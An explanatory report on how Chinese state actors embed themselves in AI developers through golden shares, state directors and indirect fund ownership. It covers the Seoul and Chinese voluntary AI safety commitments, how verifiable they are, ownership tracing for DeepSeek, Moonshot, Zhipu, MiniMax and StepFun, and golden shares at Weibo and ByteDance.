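# State Embedding in AI Companies and the Verifiability of Their Safety Commitments

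## What state embedding is, and what AI companies have promised

State embedding is the presence of a government or ruling party inside a company, through shares, directors or a party organisation. It differs from regulation, where a government sets rules from outside and the company decides how to meet them. Since 2024, many of the leading AI developers in the United States and China have made voluntary safety commitments. These are public promises, not required by law, to test, limit or report on their models. Anyone who relies on such a promise assumes that the company makes its own decisions. If an official can veto a board decision, or if senior managers also answer to a party committee, the people who signed the promise may not get to decide whether the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult.

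That is only a reason for doubt. A state embedded in a company might push for a model's release over the safety staff's objections, or it might equally insist on tests that the managers would rather skip.

Governments embed themselves in companies in three main ways. A golden share is a small shareholding, often 1%, that carries special rights such as a veto or a board seat. Its official Chinese name is "special management share". A state director is a board member whom a government body or state-owned investor has the right to appoint. A party organisation is the body that Communist Party members form inside a company, and is called a branch, general branch or committee depending on its size.

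Understanding party organisations requires some idea of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government taken together. The Party makes decisions, the government carries them out, and the same people often hold posts in both. In early 2025, for instance, Ding Xuexiang was executive vice premier in the government, a member of the Party's seven-person top committee and head of the commission that directs science and technology, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Requests that reach a company through a ministry, a state investor or its own party committee may therefore come from the same source.

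### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

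AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in full. The only promise with a date was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They promised to assess each model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold.

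An outsider can check the publishing promise in an afternoon by confirming that the framework exists and contains thresholds, and by reading the examples. (The update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) record only added names, so the February 2025 signatories apparently faced the same deadline, which was then three days away.) The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters much more and is much harder to check, because a company would break it by ignoring a risk assessment that nobody outside has seen.

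Signatories may keep information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit, but they should still share it with "trusted actors", with home governments as the leading example. Home governments may also contribute to the thresholds. If the state has no presence in a company, its home government can independently review what the public cannot see. But if that government holds a golden share or appoints a director, it has an interest in the company, and foreigners learn only as much of the withheld information as it chooses to pass on.

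### The Chinese commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart, the AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, among the signatories, as well as all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. Both belong to state-owned groups, so there is little need to ask whether the state is embedded in them.

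The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, launched the commitments. The ministry's own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a close partner of the alliance. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight in China, where industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. As a precedent, Singer cites a pledge that the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020, which later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments were voluntary in the sense that no law required the seventeen companies to sign, but a company that knew this history could reasonably have seen them as an early draft of a regulation.

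The Chinese text contains six commitments: companies will appoint a leader responsible for safety and set up a dedicated team; test models before each release or update; protect training and operational data; secure their infrastructure; disclose what their models can and cannot do; and carry out research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, in places word for word. The largest difference is that a Seoul signatory must say what level of risk would make it stop, while a Chinese signatory undertakes to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no duty to publish them and no stated consequence for crossing one. Singer suggests that the government may have found red lines too restrictive because it was anxious to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text does go further on data and infrastructure, and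 it has a line on open-source releases that the Seoul text lacks.

An updated version came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an official of the state planning commission confirmed at the event that the government supported the coalition. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had judged that the government probably supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth was still the leadership's immediate priority.

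The 2025 version keeps the first five commitments unchanged and adds a seventh, on international dialogue and the exchange of best practice. It also changes the sixth. In 2024 the signatories promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as AI agents and robots. The 2025 wording replaces this with a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, and no longer mentions agents or robots. Concordia AI reads the new text as slightly more focused on frontier safety. That is fair with respect to misuse, but the text no longer includes a promise about models that escape control.

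Concordia AI also counted five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original seventeen. However, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* states that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both accounts can be true only if the organisers carried the 2024 names over to the new list whether or not each company had endorsed the new text. The discrepancy is small, but the promise's force depends entirely on companies having made it in public, so it should be clear which companies made it. Moonshot, whose reasoning model Singer compared with DeepSeek's, is on none of the lists.

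The table sets the promises side by side, with what somebody outside the company could observe.

| Subject | Seoul (2024) | China (2024, updated 2025) | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Disclose governance measures; no set document or date | Whether the Seoul document exists, and when it appeared |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds; hold the model back if safeguards fail | Define "realistic" baselines | Whether thresholds are public, but not whether a model crossed one |
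| Testing | Assess before deployment; red-team internally and externally | Red-team before every release or update | The company's own account, and the behaviour of the released model |
| Security | Protect unreleased models against theft and insiders | Encrypt data, control access, run penetration tests | Very little, unless a breach becomes public |
| Disclosure | Report capabilities and limits; give governments more detail | Describe capabilities, limits and risks in model documentation | Whether the documents exist and, by testing, some of their accuracy |
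| Cooperation | Work toward information sharing | Take part in international dialogues (since 2025) | Attendance |

None of these texts sets a penalty for noncompliance, but CAICT did follow up by asking the Chinese signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. By July, a website listed 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the entries generic, with no detailed insight into any single company. CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, may well know how a given developer tests its models, but the public can see only a general summary.

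### Credibility and verifiability

People who ask whether to trust a safety promise are often asking about both its credibility and its verifiability. Credibility is how likely the company is to keep the promise when keeping it starts to hurt the company. Verifiability is how well an outsider could detect that the company had broken it.

The second Chinese commitment is to red-team a model before release, which means having specialists attack it in search of dangerous behaviour. A developer might have a model ready that needs three weeks of proper testing when a rival is launching on Monday. Whether the developer waits is a matter of credibility, and depends on its finances, its managers and, if the state has a presence inside it, what the officials with a say in the decision want. Those officials may want a national success by Monday, or they may be more afraid of an embarrassing incident.

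Now suppose the company does not wait, and releases the model on Monday with a document describing a thorough safety review. Outsiders can see the release date but not whether the company ran the tests. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), an independent laboratory can run its own tests and may find the model dangerous. That would not prove the company skipped its tests, since it might have run them, found the same danger and released the model anyway. To catch the breach, an outsider would need dated test records, a witness, or access to the model before launch.

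Whether a company keeps a promise is a separate question from whether outsiders can verify it. A developer might test every model faithfully for commercial reasons and still have no way to prove it to foreigners. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its Seoul framework, but this has not guaranteed that companies publish them. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

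State embedding affects the credibility of a company's safety commitments because it changes who weighs the downsides of keeping them. It may also affect verifiability by changing who holds the evidence and who is free to share it. A government that sits on the board and receives the confidential test results could vouch for the company, but a foreign government that accepted its word would be relying on a party that helps govern the company.

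### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Until recently this was a problem mainly for researchers. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no progress. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes this to the two sides' different aims: the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to try again (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On the eve of the summit, Singer had proposed that they begin with how to test models for extreme risks. He also warned against a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Apart from the reasons he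 gives, one problem with such a deal is that nobody outside China could yet check those commitments.

Beijing has warned about the risks of AI while dismissing American calls to slow its development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, though its analysis left open whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. In September the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, one of them a threat to the security of China's political regime. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official who presses a company for more of it may mean the stability of the regime rather than the dangers that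 the Seoul text describes.

The talks took place later that month, alongside trade negotiations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Trump and Xi endorsed an incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. They also set up a standing forum that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

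EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. They also had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the American side to raise the subject of checks on advanced systems before release. China's public summary did not list the subject, although seventeen Chinese companies had promised such checks in December 2024. If the governments ever write these checks into an agreement, Washington will need a way to verify that companies with Chinese officials inside them are carrying them out, and Beijing will want the same assurance about American companies.

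Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account contains no date or result for the November exchange. Ng (2026) reported the same day, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

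## Tracing state money and votes in an AI company

Shares are the easiest form of state embedding to find because shareholders leave public records. A researcher first identifies the legal entity behind the brand, then reads its share register, follows each fund on the register back to its owners, and finally works out which of those owners can vote or appoint a director.

Identifying the right company takes care because Chinese developers often file under a legal name unrelated to the product, and the founder may not be the legal representative. DeepSeek's operating company is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research. Its legal representative is Pei Tian, not the founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial site. The notice also lists 46 insured employees in 2025, which seems low for a leading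 developer, so sister companies may employ some of the staff. An inspector would want to know which company holds the models and which has the investors.

Anyone can look up a Chinese company's direct shareholders in the national enterprise registry. Many of these shareholders are limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply nearly all the money and a managing partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the shares. To find the limited partners, a researcher has to look up the partnership, and then any partnerships among its partners. Votes and board seats come last because they are the hardest to establish. They depend on articles of association and shareholder agreements, which private companies rarely publish.

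### Two registers for one company

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to trace state money and votes in AI companies. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese corporate ownership, traced the owners of five independent developers in August 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi chatbot), Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. It calculated most of the percentages itself from filings, so an outsider would have to rebuild the chain of owners to check them.

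Most of the five companies began with two layers. The upper layer is a holding company registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Venture investors and founders hold shares in the holding company, which files nothing in China. The lower layer is the Chinese operating company, which has the licences, staff and revenue. Domestic shareholders, including government bodies, hold their shares in the operating company, whose shareholder register is public.

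Two people could therefore look up the owners of the same developer and find different lists, both correct. The foreign shareholder list would show who financed the group, but outsiders can generally see it only if the company goes public. The Chinese list would show the state's money but miss most of the venture capital. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of its Beijing company, but this is not his stake in the whole group. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and the company has confirmed none of them.

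Pressure from Chinese regulators is now changing the structure. StepFun dismantled its foreign layer in April 2026, Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before a Hong Kong listing, and Zhipu listed there as a company incorporated in China. MiniMax is the only one of the five keeping a foreign parent.

### The look-through calculation

Look-through ownership is the share of a company that each final owner holds when shareholders are traced back through funds and partnerships. It is calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain of ownership, then adding the results for all chains that end at the same owner.

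Suppose a city finance bureau supplied 40% of the money in a fund that holds 11.8% of an AI company. (The 40% is invented, but 11.8% is the stake of the largest fund on Moonshot's register.) The bureau's look-through share of the company is 0.40 × 0.118, or about 4.7%. If the 40% came instead from an intermediate fund that the bureau half owned, its share would fall to about 2.4%. If the bureau also owned 10% of a second fund that held 4% of the company, its share would rise by 0.4 percentage points.

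The 4.7% measures how much the bureau gains when the company becomes more valuable, but it is a poor measure of influence because the managing partner decides how the fund votes its entire 11.8%. If an independent venture firm manages the fund, the bureau may have no say. If the bureau's own investment company manages it, the bureau controls the whole 11.8%, and would even if it had supplied only 1% of the money. A partnership agreement can also give the bureau partial influence, such as a seat on the committee that approves major decisions. Determining whether officials could hurry or delay a model's release therefore requires finding out who manages the fund.

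### Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders: Yang, Tencent through an investment vehicle, and various individuals, funds and partnerships. None is a government body. WireScreen traced these stakes to more than thirty ultimate owners, including eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1% of the company.

The largest state stake, 7.4%, belonged to the National Council for Social Security Fund, the national pension fund. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7%, the central government's agency for state-owned companies 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1%, and Shanghai's state asset agency 0.8%. The other thirteen holders were provincial, municipal and district offices with 0.1% to 0.6% each. The two largest funds on the register together hold 15.8% of the company, so even if all their money were public, some of the state's 18.1% must have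 come through other shareholders.

The eighteen bodies behind the 18.1% belong to different levels of government and invested through intermediaries, and a pension fund ordinarily invests for a return, so the stake should not be treated as a single state bloc. WireScreen does not report who manages the funds or whether any of the eighteen has rights over Moonshot's decisions. The finding does show that "privately held", the conclusion anyone would draw from the register alone, is an incomplete description.

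Zhipu's ownership is much easier to trace, because the company had to publish a prospectus to list in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. According to the prospectus figures that WireScreen reproduces, government bodies hold 4.9% and Tsinghua University, where the company began, holds 3.5%. Tsinghua is a public university, so counting its stake as state-owned would raise the state's share to 8.4%. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2% and control the company.

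MiniMax listed a day later. Its founder, Yan Junjie, controls it through shares that carry extra votes. He had 72.1% of the votes at the listing, and his vehicles held 22.7% of the shares after a sale of new shares in July 2026. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder with 12.6%. WireScreen gives no percentage for state ownership of MiniMax, which doesn't mean there is none. Even a large state shareholder would struggle to outvote Yan, though it could have contractual rights.

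StepFun is the least clear case. The state insurer China Life, Pudong Venture Capital and investment vehicles of the Shanghai government joined its funding round in January 2026. WireScreen's register for the company predates the April restructuring, so the size of their stakes is unknown.

Zhipu and MiniMax are also the only two of these five companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Both have since had to publish their ownership, which helps foreigners who want to know who is behind the signatures.

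### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek refused outside money until 2026. Reports of a first funding round at a $10 billion valuation appeared in mid-April, and by early May the reported valuation had risen to $45–50 billion. The press expected the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry known as the Big Fund, to lead the round.

Liang himself was the largest backer when the round closed in June, putting in about 20 billion of some 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, with NetEase, JD.com and several venture firms supplying most of the rest. The state directly contributed about 980 million yuan through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*,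 published on a Hangzhou news site.

The Information, an American technology news outlet, reported the deal's unusual terms, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. All investors except the national AI fund had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek itself, kept its votes and accepted no lock-up. Reuters repeated this account in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify it.

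A July filing in the company registry lists the AI fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% and the investors' partnership with about 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The fund therefore did bypass the partnership. Whether its shares carry votes and are free of the lock-up depends on contracts, and the only evidence on those terms is still the two anonymous sources. Paying 980 million yuan for 0.28% implies a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, which fits The Information's figure of more than $50 billion better than the 400 billion yuan that a source gave Jiang and Chen.

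*DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that before the round Liang had raised his direct holding from 1% to 34% and held all the votes. In August, WireScreen put his look-through interest at 81.6%. With that much control in Liang's hands, an ordinary vote worth 0.28% cannot change any decision. The fund's stake would matter only if it came with special rights, as the golden shares at Weibo, ByteDance and Alibaba do. None of these accounts mentions a director, a veto, or a right to see internal documents such as safety tests, but none rules them out, and the investment agreement is not public.

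The state money traced to Moonshot is about 65 times larger, as a percentage, than the tiny state stake in DeepSeek, but it has no known vote. The DeepSeek stake was reportedly the only outside stake that could vote.

### DeepSeek's second round

Talks on a second round began within weeks, at a valuation of around $70 billion, according to *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026). In late July DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) attributes the suspension partly to Liang's annoyance that comments he had supposedly made to earlier investors had spread online. By early August the talks had resumed with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (TechNode,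 2026).

DeepSeek eventually raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

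The registry entry followed in November. Thirty-one investors joined a second partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and 郑 reports that they too have no votes. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), a STAR Market Daily report, lists each partner's share, so their indirect stakes in DeepSeek are easy to calculate. China Mobile's investment arm has 7.65% of the partnership, which is 1.3% of DeepSeek (7.65% × 17.265%). Adding CITIC Securities (7.65%), a fund linked to China Life (4.78%), China Telecom (2.87%), two funds linked to CICC (1.91%) and one linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC (1.60%) brings the total to 26.5% of the partnership, or about 4.6% of DeepSeek.

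The AI fund is not among the partners. DeepSeek's registered capital, a nominal sum far smaller than the money raised, grew by about 3.47 million yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The new partnership accounts for all but 0.9% of the increase. The AI fund's reported 1 billion yuan is also 0.9% of the money raised, so it looks as though the fund again bought shares directly. If so, it now owns about 0.39% of DeepSeek, and state-linked investors as a whole own about 5%.

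That 5% is rough because it includes all the money from companies such as China Telecom as state money, although they also have private shareholders, and leaves out any public money inside the venture funds on the list. Unlike the 5%, WireScreen's 18.1% for Moonshot excludes state companies.

State investors gained much less influence than one might expect from the money they invested. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the new partnership, so he votes the shares that China Mobile and the others paid for. His own economic interest has fallen to about 67%, but the two investor partnerships give him the votes on roughly another 24%. According to 杨, investors who asked for better terms had almost no room to negotiate, and DeepSeek gave them little information about itself. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The AI fund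 may likewise have received special treatment in June because its own rules required it to hold its shares directly, whether or not anyone in government wanted a say in how DeepSeek is run.

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, whose investment arm is also one of the new partners, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A prospectus would probably be the first public document to set out the AI fund's rights.

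| Company | Largest holder or controlling group | State money traced | Known state votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 67%, plus the votes of the investors' partnerships | 0.28% in August 2026; about 5% since November, counting state companies | The AI fund's shares, as reported |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, across 18 government bodies | None known |
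| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua's 3.5% | Not broken down by WireScreen |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | No figure from WireScreen | None known |
| StepFun | Unclear until the new register appears | Several state investors, sizes unknown | Unknown |

### How common state money has become

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to data from PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Across China's whole private-equity market, state-affiliated investors supplied just under 79% of committed capital in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen,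 2026).

The money passes through national funds, local government vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds, which is why so little of it appears under a government name. Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) found that new capital for private funds comes mainly from state-backed investors. Foreign capital has been retreating at the same time. In January 2025, the United States began barring American investors from backing Chinese AI companies. Lazarus reports that in April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without permission.

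If public bodies supply nine-tenths of the money that funds raise, a developer that takes money from ordinary Chinese venture funds will nearly always have some state ownership a few layers up. Finding such ownership, as in Moonshot's case, is therefore weak evidence that anyone in government chose the company, and even weaker evidence that they direct it. A direct stake, a state-run managing partner or a special right in the company's articles is much stronger evidence.

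### Where the method goes wrong

The simplest error is to rely on reports published before a deal closes. In May 2026, Lazarus named the Big Fund as DeepSeek's lead investor and wrote that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. A month later, the lead investor turned out to be Liang, and the state's money came from a different fund and made up about 2% of the total.

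A percentage of a partnership is also easy to mistake for a percentage of a company. Reporting China Mobile's 7.65% as a share of DeepSeek would overstate its stake nearly sixfold. Adding overlapping categories can likewise overstate the state's stake. Besides the 18.1%, WireScreen traced 4.5% of Moonshot to state enterprises and 3.6% to government guidance funds, which invest public money to promote chosen industries. It deliberately does not add these figures together, because a guidance fund's money may already be counted under the finance bureau that supplied it.

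The last name in an ownership chain is not always the real owner. WireScreen attributes 1.7% and 1.0% of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, and treats these as personal holdings in addition to the company's. But Tencent's share of the first-round partnership was worth about 2.8% of DeepSeek at the time, close to the founders' combined 2.7%. Chinese technology groups with foreign parents often register domestic holdings in their founders' names, so the founders' holdings may well be Tencent's own stake. Contracts can also hide control, and a state body could use either method. According to 杨, the travel company Ctrip invested in DeepSeek through a Shanghai firm that it controls by agreement, so tracing only the shares could miss the connection.

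Registers also go out of date quickly. WireScreen's 0.28% figure for DeepSeek was accurate on 6 August 2026 and badly out of date by 19 November. Even a current register covers only shareholders, so it does not show party committees. A company with no state money may still have one, and the company's managers may sit on it.

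## What golden shares and state directors are entitled to do

Other shareholders can normally outvote a shareholder with 1% of the votes. A golden share is an exception that the company has accepted. Chinese law allows this exception because, under the Company Law, shareholders in an ordinary limited company vote in proportion to the capital they have committed unless the articles of association provide otherwise.

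Suppose a state fund buys 1% of a developer with a three-member board, and the developer's articles let the fund appoint one director and require its consent to any merger. The fund's director sees the papers that reach the board and can vote on decisions such as whether to launch a product, but will often be outvoted by the other two directors. The fund can block a merger even if the owners of the other 99% support it, but it cannot force one through.

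Companies write these rights into their articles of association, a shareholder agreement, or both. The articles (called the charter or certificate of incorporation in the United States) bind the company, its directors and every shareholder, including those who join later. A shareholder agreement is a contract and generally binds only the people who signed it. A decision that ignores a veto in the articles may be invalid, but one that only breaches a shareholder agreement may stand, and the wronged shareholder usually has to seek a remedy from a court or an arbitrator.

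Chinese companies must file their articles of association with the registration authority, but the public registry shows only the names of shareholders and directors, not the text of the articles. Nobody has to file a shareholder agreement. Outsiders can therefore often find out that a state fund owns 1% of a company and that an official sits on its board, but they cannot learn which decisions need the fund's consent. The situation with DeepSeek's state shareholder is roughly the same.

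### From state newspapers to private platforms

The Chinese golden share began as a way for the state to sell stakes in its media companies. In November 2013 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (2013) adopted a reform programme that included trying out "special management shares" at important state-owned media groups that had become commercial companies. These groups were losing ground to social media and needed money. The South China Morning Post's *China eases grip on media industry* reported that the leadership was open to private and even foreign investment, but wanted the Party's publicity departments or their investment units to keep controlling stakes. A share with special rights offered a way to sell more without giving up control of what the newspapers printed. An analysis by the China Research Center found that some elements of the programme favoured expression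 and others favoured control, "with control perhaps gaining ground".

Within three years, officials were applying the idea to private companies that the state had never owned. The online publishing rules of February 2016 included a special management share requirement. Conventus Law (2016), a legal publisher, said it was unclear how the requirement would apply and warned that it would disturb the existing ownership of internet companies. By May, officials had spent months consulting online news providers about the plan, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, although the draft regulation then open for public comment did not mention it. Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016) described a proposal for popular video platforms to sell 1% to 10% of their shares to a state-owned enterprise, which would oversee their production and decision-making.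 The article pointed out that the holder of an ordinary golden share usually stays out of daily business.

In the same year, China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report that the NZ Herald carried in 2023. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all online news providers to adopt the system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by the corporate-data company Sayari. The regulation itself is a little narrower, since it covers only providers that meet certain conditions and leaves the details to later rules.

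Early deals followed the advice closely. People.cn, the online arm of the Party's main newspaper, paid 7.2 million yuan for 1.5% of Tiexue, a military news and discussion site. People.cn was to appoint a board member and review all content on the site, according to PYMNTS. At the news app Yidian Zixun, Beijing's internet regulator and a state fund paid 70 million yuan for 1%. According to a person familiar with the deal, cited in Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms*, a mid-level official from the regulator then worked from the company's office as a "special board member" and could veto editorial decisions.

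Both companies had a commercial reason to accept the share. Yidian Zixun wanted video licences, and someone close to the Tiexue deal expected the arrangement to help with "all kinds of licenses". It is hard to say how much of the state's influence comes from the share, because an agency that controls a company's licences can already get most of what it wants from the company. The share also gives the agency someone inside the company who knows its plans.

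### Weibo

The social media platform Weibo has disclosed more about its golden share than ByteDance or Alibaba, because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and it has to explain its structure to investors. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (April 2026) describes the golden share under the heading "Minority Investment in Weimeng".

Weimeng is a Beijing company that holds Weibo's main licences and its domain names. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Weibo Corporation, which is registered in the Cayman Islands, owns no shares in Weimeng. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company are the registered owners of 99% of Weimeng. They have irrevocably given their voting rights to a Weibo subsidiary, pledged their shares to it and granted it an option to buy them. Under other contracts, nearly all of Weimeng's profits go to the same subsidiary.

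WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology owns the remaining 1%, for which it paid 10.7 million yuan in April 2020. It has the rights of an ordinary investor to a proportionate share of any profits, and three further rights:

- It may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors.
- It may veto "certain matters related to content decision".
- It may veto certain future financings of Weimeng.

WangTouTongDa is not a party to the contracts that bind the four employees, so Weibo cannot buy its 1% of Weimeng, take it as a pledge or vote it. Although the employees hold almost all the shares, WangTouTongDa is the only shareholder that decides its own votes. Weibo tells its investors that it still controls Weimeng. This must be right for ordinary business, since Weibo commands 99% of the votes and presumably chooses the other two directors, but not for matters subject to the vetoes.

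The price suggests that the buyer was not looking for a return. The buyer paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weimeng, which values the company at 1.07 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Weimeng and a smaller sister company, with their subsidiaries, had about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025. But the contracts leave Weimeng's shareholders little profit, so the low price does not necessarily mean that officials forced Weibo to accept a discount.

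Weibo's account of the investment calls WangTouTongDa a "third-party minority stake holder" and does not mention the state. ETCentric's *China Boosts Control by Buying Stakes in ByteDance, Weibo* described the buyer as state-backed, and Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management* traced it to an investment fund run by the Cyberspace Administration. A foreign investor who read only the description of the rights could mistake the holder for a small private investor with unusually good terms.

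The word "certain" also leaves the scope of the veto unclear. The published wording could cover decisions as large as whether Weibo may open a new video section or as small as individual posts. Weibo does not name the director, describe any use of the investor's veto, or reproduce the agreement.

The Cyberspace Administration can summon a news provider for questioning and order it to correct a problem. A provider that fails to do so faces a warning, a fine, a suspension or the loss of its licence. Weimeng's current news licence runs only until July 2028. The regulator may publicise its questioning of a company, whereas Weibo's disclosure mentions no obligation for the state investor to announce or explain a veto. An outsider trying to establish who made a decision would therefore find the state investor's use of its share harder to observe than the regulator's use of its powers.

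### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance's golden share is in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that held some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology had taken a 1% stake and a board seat, a change registered on 30 April 2021. Three state entities owned the buyer, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration. "Wangtou" is short for "internet investment", so a shareholder name that begins with it may indicate a golden share.

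The stake became international news in August 2021, while Beijing was tightening its regulation of technology companies. Its terms are less clear than Weibo's, and the register does not show whether the investor has a veto over content or anything else. A reasonable guess is that the terms resemble Weibo's, since the buyers are related and the deals were a year apart.

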